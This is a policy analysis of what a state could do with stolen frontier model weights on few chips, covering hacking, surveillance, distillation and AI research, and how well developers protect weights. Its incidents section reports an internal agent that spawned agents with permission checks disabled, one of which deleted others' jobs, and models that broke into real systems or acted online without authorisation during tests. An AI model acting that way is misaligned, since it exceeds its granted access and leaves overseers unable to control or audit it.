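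Intelligence analysts mostly need a model to read text, not write it. Input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens on Anthropic's price list, so we can reasonably assume they also take about a fifth as much computing. Suppose an agency has a million tokens of messages and documents, or about 750,000 words, on each of 10,000 people. To read it all in a week, it would need about 32 chips. Doing the same for 1.4 billion people would take 3.7 million chips, more than China has. A chip shortage would protect most of a population from this kind of reading, but it would do almost nothing to protect the diplomats, officials and dissidents whom an intelligence service cares about most.

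Advice takes even less computing. A weapons programme might have a few hundred specialists, and a single server could give each of them an agent. If they asked a thousand hard questions a day between them, and the model generated a million tokens of reasoning for each, the programme would need 12 servers, with 96 chips in total. These figures don't show whether the advice would help. The specialists would still need materials, equipment and time to test the answers, however many chips they had.

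ChinaTalk's very uncertain estimate is 45,000 H100 equivalents for surveillance, military and industrial uses. If that is roughly right, China could use those chips to run more than 500 projects the size of the HAWK attack at once.

### From one server to a national fleet

The table puts these uses in order, assuming 1,000 output tokens a second from eight chips.

| Use | Assumption | Chips | Share of one million chips |
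|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for a published flaw | $1,000 over half a day | 8 | 0.0008% |
| Search one operating system for flaws | $20,000 in a day | 16 | 0.0016% |
| Find a weakness like the one in HAWK | $100,000 in 60 hours | 32 | 0.003% |
| Read the files on 10,000 people | 1 million tokens each in a week | 32 | 0.003% |
| Hack 30 organisations | Five requests a second | 40 | 0.004% |
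| Advise a weapons programme | 1,000 long answers a day | 96 | 0.01% |
| Search 1,000 open-source projects | $20 million in a month | 500 | 0.05% |
| Use up Project Glasswing's credits | $100 million in a month | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| Scan the work of 1 million programmers | $41,700 each per month | 1 million | 100% |
| Read the files on 1.4 billion people | 1 million tokens each in a week | 3.7 million | 370% |

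A reasonable cutoff for small-fleet uses is around 100 chips, or a dozen servers. Uses below that cutoff would continue through almost any chip shortage, since a government gives up its least valuable uses first. The uses in the middle are harder to judge. If each one needed as many chips as the rental limit allows, about 38 times more than the estimate, the open-source search would take 2 percent of the fleet and the Glasswing credits 9 percent. A government with a tenth as many chips would then have to consider carefully whether each was worth the chips it used.

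### Longer reasoning and larger teams

Two trends are pushing the number of chips a task can use in opposite directions. The first is toward longer reasoning and larger teams of agents, which raises the number. Ord expected that someone might increase inference compute by a very large factor, such as 100,000, for a small number of important tasks. At the time, most methods stopped improving long before that point, but OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

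If the most valuable discoveries took 10,000 times as much computing as the attack on HAWK, a government would need about 300,000 chips to make one in 60 hours. Making discoveries that quickly would then be a mass use, which the controls would limit. But a government that could wait 25 days would need only 30,000 chips, and a country with 100,000 could spare that many for a top priority. Longer reasoning therefore strengthens the case for the controls most when the government that stole the weights is in a hurry or wants many such discoveries.

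Getting answers quickly also takes more chips, because a server is most efficient when it works on many tasks at once, which slows each one down. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Adding more agents can't always replace speed, since some problems have to be solved one step after another. In a crisis, a thief who wanted the same answer ten times sooner might need 30 times as many chips.

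Long tasks also fill a chip's memory, because the server keeps a record of what each agent has read. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, a server with eight B300s handled 384 agents. They ran 196 on eight B200s, which have a third less memory, and even then the server had to keep more of its records in slower memory. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H20, struggled to run K3 on this kind of work at all. Many of China's foreign chips are Hoppers, so a thief there might need considerably more of them than these estimates suggest.

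### Falling costs

Falling costs, however, tend to reduce the number of chips a use needs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips fell as fast, a use that takes 1,000 chips today would take 77 after one year and six after two. At that point, the memory needed to hold the weights would set the minimum.

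Anthropic's own prices have fallen quickly too. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens in April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists a June price of $50 for Mythos Preview's successor, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $40 for the latest version. At that price, the 800 million tokens used in the HAWK attack would cost $32,000.

Prices probably fall faster than the number of chips a thief needs, because a company can lower its price by accepting a smaller profit, without changing how it runs the model. Discounts also mean that the same bill can cover very different amounts of computing. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, and on Mythos 5.1 it charges $0.25 per million tokens for text the model has read recently, compared with $10 for new text.

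Some of the savings also come from newer chips and newer models, which the thief may not have. And a model that reaches a given benchmark score cheaply may not be able to do a long, unfamiliar job, like the attack on HAWK, as cheaply.

Of the ways to run a model on fewer chips, better software is the easiest for a thief to use too. SemiAnalysis found that performance on DeepSeek V4 improved 100-fold within 26 days of its release, as engineers adapted their programs to the new model. A thief would start without the developer's software, so it might need many more chips in the first weeks than later. If its software were 100 times less efficient than the estimates above assume, a project like the HAWK attack would take about 3,000 chips at first. That is still only 0.3 percent of a million chips, and a government could assign its best engineers to improve the software.

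Suppose that better software and cheaper methods cut the number of chips threefold a year instead of 13-fold.

| Yearly fall in chips needed | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1,000 | 77 | 6 |
| Threefold | 1,000 | 333 | 111 |

Even at the slower rate, a use that needs 1,000 chips today would be near the 100-chip threshold within two years, and chip controls would then do little to limit it.

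This applies to tasks that stay the same, such as finding a weakness in a cipher whose design is fixed, but it applies less well to a contest. If American companies use a larger fleet to find and repair the flaws in their software, a thief has to look harder for the ones they missed, and may need more chips even as each search takes less computing. But people install repairs slowly, which limits how much a large fleet helps the defender. Lohn notes that some important systems are hard to shut down or restart, and that a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could turn such a flaw into a working exploit in less than a day for under $2,000.

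## Can the output of a few copies have large-scale effects?

A few copies of a stolen model can have large effects if people can reuse their output without running the model again. A method for breaking a cipher can be reused this way, and chip controls do little to stop it. Training data and better research methods can also be reused, but a thief needs chips to turn them into a new model and to run it. AI labour can't be reused, because every further hour of work takes more computing.

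### Outputs that last

Suppose an output takes F chip-hours to make and u chip-hours each time someone uses it. Using it n times then takes a total of

F + nu

chip-hours. When an AI agent answers a customer's letter, F is close to zero and u is the whole cost, so a million letters take a million times as much computing as one. Heim's virtual employees work this way. When an agent writes an exploit, nearly all the cost is in F. The finished exploit is an ordinary computer program, and an attacker can run it against every machine that still has the flaw without going back to the model. The deployment-scale argument concerns nu, so it doesn't apply where u is zero.

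Software flaws are the best-documented example. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says Mythos Preview can find more than 10,000 of them. An attack on a cipher could have wider effects, since thousands of products may rely on the same cipher. Someone who found an attack like the one on HAWK, but practical and against a widely used scheme, could break one key after another with ordinary computers.

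Such outputs can lose their value. Once a machine's owner fixes a flaw, a thief can't use it against that machine, so a thief who wants lasting access to well-maintained systems has to keep finding new flaws and spend F each time. A method for breaking a cipher usually stays useful for longer, because replacing a cipher across the internet takes years, and a spy can still decrypt messages recorded before the change.

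Other lasting outputs can be used to develop AI. A thief could use a few servers to write training data for a new model, or to look for better ways of building one.

### Distillation from stolen weights

Distillation produces a set of training examples, which a company can use to train any number of new models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of collecting such examples from American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies paid for at least some of this access, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' regional restrictions.

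The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but they don't measure how much it improved the new models. At least one detail looks wrong, because they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release it until that September. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives more specific figures from Anthropic. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them.

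Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. A thief could generate that much text with very few chips. One server running the stolen model at 5,000 tokens a second would generate 432 million tokens a day, or 10 billion in about 23 days.

| Tokens of training data | One server at 5,000 tokens a second | One server at 1,000 tokens a second |
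|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 9 days | 46 days |
| 10 billion | 23 days | 116 days |
| 100 billion | 231 days | 1,157 days |

The slower speed is the one used for agents on long jobs in the earlier estimates of small-fleet uses. Writing training examples is easier, because the questions can be short and, with nobody waiting for a reply, the server can answer many at once. Even at the slower speed, 50 servers would write 100 billion tokens in 23 days.

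The thief may want to generate extra text and keep only the best. Ord describes how a developer can have a model attempt many proofs or programs, check which ones work, and train the next model only on those. With essays, the model could revise each one several times and keep the best version. If the thief kept one answer in ten, ten servers would need 23 days to produce 10 billion good tokens.

Stealing the weights saves the distiller little money. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of Mythos 5 in June 2026, 10 billion tokens cost $500,000. The main benefit is avoiding the developer's defences. The agencies advise American companies to detect distillers by their patterns of use and to alter the answers they get, but neither measure works against someone who runs the model privately. A thief can also read all the model's reasoning and record the probability it gives to every possible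 next token. A student model learns more from those probabilities than from the chosen token alone. The thief can even distil a model that the developer has never released.

### Where distillation needs chips again

A thief already has a working model, so it needs a reason to make another. It might want a model it can publish without revealing the theft, or a smaller one that suits its own chips. It might also want to add the stolen model's skills to a model it already has.

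Adding those skills takes few chips. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so training an existing model of the same size on 10 billion tokens would take three servers about 23 days at the faster speed. Training also needs more memory, so a large model would require more servers. Training a model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes a thousand times as much arithmetic, but several Chinese companies have already done this.

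Distillation also doesn't replace all of a developer's own training and experiments. Epoch AI notes that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, with its own trial and error, to reason well across many kinds of task. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch's author guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it, and calls the evidence patchy.

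The student then needs chips every time someone uses it. For example, the agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. K3 came out only weeks after Fable 5, so Moonshot must have added the data late in K3's training. The data did not help Moonshot serve the model, and the company soon had to turn away new subscribers because it didn't have enough chips.

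Distilling the stolen model into a smaller one would let the thief run more copies on the same chips, but each copy would be less capable. In Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with models distilled from it, R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and scores 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 7 billion weights needs about a fifth of the arithmetic per token, so the same chips could run roughly five times as many copies, but it scores only 49.1 percent. The original developer can also make small versions of its model, and often does, so the thief remains at a disadvantage.

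### AI research with few chips

A stolen model might also help a rival invent better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three ways a shortage of chips could slow this down. A laboratory needs chips to run the AI systems that do its research, to test their ideas in experiments, and to train the resulting model.

Running the AI researchers may be the easiest part of automating AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. A rival with a tenth of that compute could run hundreds of thousands.

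Present use is much smaller. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. At the rental price of $1.50 an hour used earlier, that would pay for at most 17 chips. If OpenAI's prices exceed its costs by as much as Anthropic's appear to, the researcher was using only about one chip. A rival could then give 1,000 researchers this much help with about 1,000 chips.

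OpenAI's heaviest users need far more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day. By the same method, 1,000 researchers spending at that rate would need about 43,000 of the chips in a fleet of 100,000.

Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. A thief would need good inference code to run a stolen model efficiently on Huawei's chips, so the model would be least reliable at the first task the thief needed it for.

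Some discoveries need few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 advances in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much computing the inventors had used. About half of the advances would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, used one machine with eight much older chips. Barnett concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow rivals' progress in methods, although he would like AI to advance more slowly.

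His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still works in a large model. The amount of hardware used for a typical advance has also been doubling each year. If that continues, the median advance will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which is still only 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000.

A better method can be the most valuable output for a country short of chips, because it can get more work out of every chip the country has, whatever the chips are used for. Even if the developer's country learns of the method and gains as much from it, the thief can still do more than it could before.

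### Experiments need chips too

Most ideas fail, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some advances depend on scale, so small experiments might not reveal their value. It calls the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky.

The answer depends largely on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace another and zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it for AI research in two ways, using limited data. In the basic estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, so a stolen model could make up for much of a thief's shortage of chips. When the estimate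 allows for experiments growing along with the largest models, the elasticity is near zero, so a stolen model would achieve little without more chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that lies between these results:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes people and AI agents, and research compute means the chips that run experiments. The next table applies the formula to a thief and a leading developer.

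| Thief's labour, relative to the leader's | Thief's chips for experiments, relative to the leader's | Thief's pace, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 100% |
| Equal | One-tenth | 35% |
| One-tenth | One-tenth | 10% |

Heim's claim that ten times the compute provides ten times the AI researchers corresponds to the last row if people do little of the work. A thief with many good human researchers would be closer to the middle row.

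By the same formula, if the stolen model multiplied the thief's research labour by ten and the thief had the same number of chips for experiments, its software progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as before the theft. A theft could therefore speed up a rival's research a great deal and still leave it well behind.

The best evidence of how much AI helps research comes from a company with plenty of chips. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. Estimates of the rate of improvement range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

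Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace, because progress depends on more than labour. Tadepalli thinks more chips for experiments explain much of the change, which would put AI's share below 50 percent. He infers this from Anthropic's incentive to buy more research compute as its researchers became faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training is a different use of chips from experiments.

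OpenAI's experience suggests that even a rich laboratory can always use more chips. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers used about 85 percent of the freed capacity for experiments on other models. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles to research shrink.

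Anthropic also treats the knowledge behind its progress as something a rival could reuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival that learned such details would need to run far fewer experiments, but the weights alone would reveal only some of those details.

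### The dispute over AI-built successors

How much a lead in research matters depends on what happens when AI can build its own successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think this point may be months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang and others see it as another step in AI's ordinary development, and think tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner.

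Suppose Anthropic's camp is right and a rival steals a model that can do nearly all AI research. The rival starts level with the developer but works at a tenth of the pace, so it needs ten months to do what the developer does in one. The chip controls would then be very valuable. A second theft would also be very valuable to the rival, because it could gain more from the theft than from months of its own research.

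Some obstacles are the same for everyone. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* counts training time among the main limits on how fast AI could improve itself. Forethought also thinks better methods could shorten experiments and training. That would help a laboratory with few chips too, though one with many could test the new methods sooner.

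If Huang's camp is right, neither the theft nor the lead in research matters much, and the number of chips matters mainly for ordinary economic work. Heim's argument doesn't depend on AI suddenly improving itself.

A theft would make it especially hard to slow frontier AI development, as Anthropic wants to do. Rhodium explains that the United States could accept a slowdown only if China slowed down too. A rival with stolen weights could keep improving the model while American companies paused, and it would progress faster than them even at a tenth of their usual pace.

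### Which outputs escape the controls?

| Output | Chips to make it | Chips to use it | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a software flaw | A server or two | None | Almost none |
| Practical attack on a cipher | Perhaps dozens, if the search succeeds | None beyond ordinary computers | Almost none |
| Training data for distillation | One server to a few dozen | Some to train the student, many to serve it widely | Delay the student and limit its use |
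| More efficient method | From eight to a thousand or more | Some for every use of AI | Delay the discovery and limit the gain |
| Research that needs very large experiments | Many thousands | Many thousands | Slow it heavily |
| AI labour | In proportion to the work | No lasting output | Limit it directly |

The controls do almost nothing to stop a thief from finding exploits and attacks on ciphers, though a shortage of chips could reduce how many it finds, especially if it has to search a lot of software. The controls mostly delay distillation and the development of better methods. The length of the delay depends on whether the thief already has a good model to train further and enough chips for its experiments. The controls work best against AI labour and very large experiments, because a few servers can't do either at a useful speed.

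Small specialised models fall between these groups. Epoch AI thinks distillation saves much more computing when the student needs only a narrow set of skills. R1's 7-billion-weight student does much worse than R1 on science questions but scores 92.8 percent on a test of competition mathematics, against 97.3 percent for R1. At half a byte per weight, the student takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If a thief could distil a militarily useful skill into a model that small, the thief could run millions of copies on hardware that the chip controls don't cover.

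## How well can developers protect weights against a state?

In 2026 the leading AI developers can probably keep most criminals away from their weights, but not a capable state that makes stealing them a priority. Anthropic admits this about its own defences and thinks no other company does better. Newer technical defences would mostly slow a theft. The strictest measures would change how companies do research, which is one reason they haven't adopted them.

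### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and identified 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. It then defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
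|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and up-to-date software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, a programme against insider threats, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers |
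| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

Security level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop routine operations by institutions that can each run more than 100 of them a year. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A developer would need SL5 to stop a state that badly wanted a frontier model.

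At SL5, a developer would keep every copy of the weights, except those that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection. Nobody could work near the weights unsupervised, and the developer would write its own software or buy it from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this. Developers would need new hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights, and probably help from national security agencies. RAND thought the work might take five years.

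The independent layers matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. An attacker with an even chance against each layer would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. But Lohn warned in his April 2026 testimony that layered defence breaks down against an AI attacker that keeps probing and learns the weaknesses. An attacker with a 90 percent chance against each layer would get through all eight 43 percent of the time.

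A state can also try repeatedly, and it needs to succeed only once. If a defence stops 95 percent of attempts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed. The state can spread those attempts over several American developers and concentrate on the one with the weakest security.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because many of the national security experts said most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

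### Where the developers stand

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to a security blog's summary of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers, but it can't inspect its rivals' systems, so its claim is better evidence about Anthropic than about the others.

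That would put Anthropic at about SL3, or slightly below it if RAND's standard for insiders is stricter. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a similar outside estimate, guessing that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies don't publish their levels. But the security reviews that the Financial Times reported on in December 2026 found both OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers.

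In its policy, Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises to adopt alone. It recommends roughly SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, but itself commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models. It also recommends roughly SL4 for models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. For those models, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security and full records of its AI development, but not SL4.

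One test for the second threshold is whether AI progress has doubled in speed and AI's role in doing the research is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which would put the company at or near that point.

The policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model that can find flaws in any operating system doesn't trigger the SL4 recommendation unless it crosses a threshold for something else. Yet hacking and codebreaking provide the best evidence that a few copies of a stolen model could do serious damage.

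Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. The company keeps adding data centres from different providers, some less secure than others, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. It also expects rivals to have more reason to steal weights as developers get better at stopping other kinds of copying, such as distilling a model through fake accounts.

### The incidents of 2026

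Anthropic's published incidents from 2026 include several access and monitoring failures, but no known theft of weights. In April, it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors could use Mythos Preview, then restricted to selected partners, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They didn't get the model's weights, any customer data or access to the company's main networks.

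On the same contractor platforms, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people hired through outside companies. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it said that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these companies.

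A spy in such a job would have had a model without those filters, running on Anthropic's chips. For a small project, that could be nearly as useful as the weights, and the spy's government would need no chips of its own. But the developer can end this access at any time and may have a record of everything the spy asked.

In another failure, this one inside Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic wasn't monitoring any of them and discovered the problem only because one deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to check. Nothing suggests that the agents copied weights, but a developer that can't reconstruct what its own agents did might also struggle to spot a careful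 intruder.

In two further sets of incidents, models attacked outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported in July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in the test setup gave them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a separate test. In both cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The incidents show that developers may soon have to defend against AI models that can break into computer systems, though neither case involved stolen weights.

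Code has leaked too. Lohn mentions a spring 2026 leak of Anthropic's software that exposed a routine for sabotaging models trained to copy its product. He also says AI companies now hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. A hacker who stole such a list would get some of the most valuable output of a frontier model without the weights or any chips.

### Technical defences

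The simplest defence is to limit how much data can leave a data centre. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while answers to customers are mostly text. If the connection can carry little more than those answers, copying the whole model through it takes a long time. RAND's SL4 requires hardware to enforce such a limit, so that an intruder can't lift it by changing the software. Some of the experts thought this measure would be extremely useful and barely affect customers, while others thought it would severely harm the service without stopping a thief.

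Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access weights, a ban on running unapproved programs, and hourly login checks for the most powerful accounts. It has blacked out its caveats about six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

A limit on volume doesn't stop an intruder from hiding data in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to detect this. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, well-protected computer can run the same model with the same seed and check whether it would have written the same text. Untampered answers sometimes differ slightly because chips round numbers differently, so the second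 computer estimates how likely each token was and flags those that rounding can't explain. Checking finished text takes less computing than writing it because the computer can process many tokens at once.

In tests on a 30-billion-weight model, this limited an intruder to using less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. That would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so the minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model from a data centre that sends out about a terabyte a day would rise from one day to more than 200 days.

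The result is promising, but Kimi K3 is nearly 100 times larger than the largest model tested. The method also protects only one route, so it doesn't cover theft from backup copies or research computers, or theft by a dishonest employee. It fails if the intruder also controls the checker.

A delay of 200 days gives the developer far more time to notice a theft. It also makes the stolen model less valuable, since Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in less time. But an older model can still be dangerous. Mythos Preview, which found the attack on HAWK, would be useful to a hacker even after two newer versions had replaced it.

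Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) find in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights would shorten a theft, so estimates based on the full file size overstate how long it would take. They also tested watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that identify a stolen copy, and found them cheap and effective. A watermark could help prove a theft if the thief published or sold the model. It would be of little use against a government that kept the model secret, because outsiders could not examine the copy.

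Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. The hardware encrypts data moving between chips and blocks unauthorised programs from reading the memory. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported it, though RAND considered it promising but not ready for commercial use in 2024. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 percent and that most inference still runs without it. Confidential computing also leaves the weights unencrypted in the chip's memory, because the chip has to read them constantly.

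CloakLM is software that scatters a model's weights around memory, so that someone who copies the raw contents gets scrambled weights. In tests, the model ran at nearly its normal speed. But Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and their method doesn't work against an attacker who controls the server's operating system. A state that made the theft a top priority might well gain that control.

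### What the government could require

Lohn thinks the government should make developers protect their models. He considers the state laws in California and New York too vague about security and wants a more specific federal standard. That standard could apply only to companies that can afford to meet it. California's law, for example, uses $500 million in revenue as one of its tests. If Congress won't act, he suggests that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to order developers to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches. The Transportation Security Administration has issued similar orders for pipelines and railways.

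He also wants CISA and the National Security Agency to exchange threat warnings with the companies. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case and adds that unreleased models are the most valuable targets. It warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about these models than American officials do. The weak point of these plans is CISA, which Lohn describes as short-staffed after layoffs and with uncertain leadership.

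AI companies want energy, water, financial backing and lighter regulation for their data centres. In his broadest proposal, Lohn argues that Congress should first demand assurances that they can protect the technology, so that China doesn't get the benefit. This would give the government considerable leverage, but Lohn doesn't say how strong the protection should be. If Congress required SL5 immediately, probably no company would qualify. Requiring SL4 by a fixed date would be more realistic, though it might not stop a state's most determined effort.

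### Would strict security slow research too much?

The main objection to strict security is that it slows research, because researchers at a frontier company constantly run, modify and test its models. Some of RAND's experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless the company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of work in the field, says company security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. It also says the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt.

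Developers can avoid part of this burden because researchers can often use a model through a restricted program that returns results but never lets them copy the weights. Weights are also easier to isolate than know-how because they can stay in one guarded place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting know-how to cause more conflict between security and productivity. At the highest security levels, it could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations.

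Competition makes the remaining burden harder to accept. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safety measures while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company therefore made some of its commitments conditional on rivals doing the same. A mandatory standard like Lohn's would largely solve this problem among American companies, because all of them would have to meet it. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, most of whom publish the weights of their best models and so have little to protect.

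Suppose strict isolation slowed American developers by 10 percent, so that they lost a little over a month of progress a year. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, so a theft could erase a six-month lead at once. On those figures, isolation would be worth the delay if it lowered the yearly chance of a theft by more than 20 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if a thief could also use the stolen model to do serious harm. But the developer bears the slowdown, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so a company left to decide alone will probably choose too little security.

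## Do these uses shift the main burden of defence onto weight security?

Weight security becomes the main defence against a few of the uses that need little compute. Breaking a cipher or writing exploits for well-defended software takes too few chips for export controls to stop, and rivals' own models aren't yet as good at these tasks as a stolen model would be, so preventing the theft is the best defence. But a rival can do a lot of ordinary hacking and intelligence work without stealing a model, and making the targets harder to attack helps more against that. Chip controls remain the main defence against mass uses.

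### A copy that nobody can withdraw

A job that needs 32 chips is far below any limit a government could enforce, so chip controls could do almost nothing to stop it after the model weights are stolen.

The developer can't take the file back either. When contractors misused access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic could cut them off because the model was still on its own systems. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), developers who release a model openly permanently lose the ability to monitor users, control their access or withdraw the model. A secret theft puts the file in fewer hands, but the developer can never withdraw the thief's copy.

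Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints. For a stolen model that runs on a few servers, the last good chokepoint is the developer's own data centre. A government can correct a mistake in its chip controls later, because the thief will want new chips as the old ones wear out. But it can't undo the theft of a model file, which loses value only as better models appear.

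### A simple model of the loss

The "main burden" could mean the largest share of the remaining risk, or it could mean the defence that saves the most. A simple model shows how these differ:

expected loss = p × (S + s × M)

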